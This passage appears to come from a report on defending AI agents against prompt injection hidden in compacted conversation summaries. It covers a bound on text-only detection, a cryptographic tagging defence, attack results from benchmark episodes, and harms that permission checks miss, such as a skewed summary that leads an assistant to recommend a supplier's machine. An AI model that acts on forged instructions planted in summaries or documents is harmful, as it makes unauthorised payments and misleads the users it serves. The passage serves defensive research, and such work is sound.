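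Fei and colleagues prove that no reader of the text alone can fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system permits payment to the account in a genuine record, and p_A the probability for a forged one. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far genuine and forged texts differ statistically. Suppose that 10% of genuine notices and 30% of forged ones have an odd layout, and that they are otherwise alike. The distance is 0.2. A system that rejects odd layouts accepts 90% of the genuine notices and 70% of the forged ones, and no other test of the text can widen that gap of 20 points. If the attacker copies the usual layout, the gap falls to zero.

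The proposed fix is to give the agent and the policy writer different text. The application attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. At compaction, it copies those messages unchanged and records their order and number. Before deriving a policy, it checks that the list is authentic and complete. The policy writer receives only that list, while the agent can still work from the summary. If any check fails, the policy permits nothing.

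The table shows results for 40 attacked episodes.

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Tagged user messages | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Tagged user messages | Summary, as a tool's output | 0 | 19 |
| Tagged user messages | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| The user's request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

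The checks took less than half a millisecond per request. In the shop, the policy writer would also receive the manager's £200 rule, because she typed it as a user. An attacker who tampers with the stored messages can block a permission but can't change what it allows.

Even with the fix in place and the agent reading the summary, 5 or 6 of the 40 policies still allowed the attacker's call, because the user's request had not specified the recipient. The fix also can't verify a detail that the user leaves to a document, such as the account number on an invoice. Fei and colleagues tested it on replayed benchmark sessions and have not yet built it into a commercial agent.

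OpenAI has adopted a simpler version. Since October 15, 2026, the component that reviews actions in its coding agent Codex has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues rewrote stored summaries to include a claim that the user had a payment pending. The older reviewer approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the newer one approved none. However, Fei and colleagues' own imitation of this rule accepted false user messages from files the agent could write to, while the tagged version rejected those messages.

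### Harms that no permission check catches

A permission check can only examine actions. Suppose the support worker asks which coffee machine the shop should stock, and the compressor has deleted a rival machine's best features. The assistant recommends the supplier's machine, and the worker orders it herself. The assistant makes no tool call before the harm is done. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude harms of this kind, such as a misleading summary. If the assistant places the order itself, the order still passes the check, because the supplier is approved and the price is within the limit.

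The same is true of a permitted action taken for the wrong reason. If the returns policy is missing from the search results, the assistant might refund £150 for a machine returned after 20 days, when the shop allows 14. The refund is permitted because it goes to the right customer and is below £200. The assistant might also turn down a valid return, which involves no tool call.

The shop can turn some of these judgements into checks. For example, the refund tool could compare the purchase date with the 14-day limit, because both are plain data. Nobody can write a similar rule for choosing the best machine. That recommendation depends on the evidence that reaches the model, so the shop has to protect the evidence with source quotas and reserved places. Asking the worker to approve each order would add little unless she can also see what the assistant did not see. Narisetty and colleagues also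 warn that people tire of approval requests.
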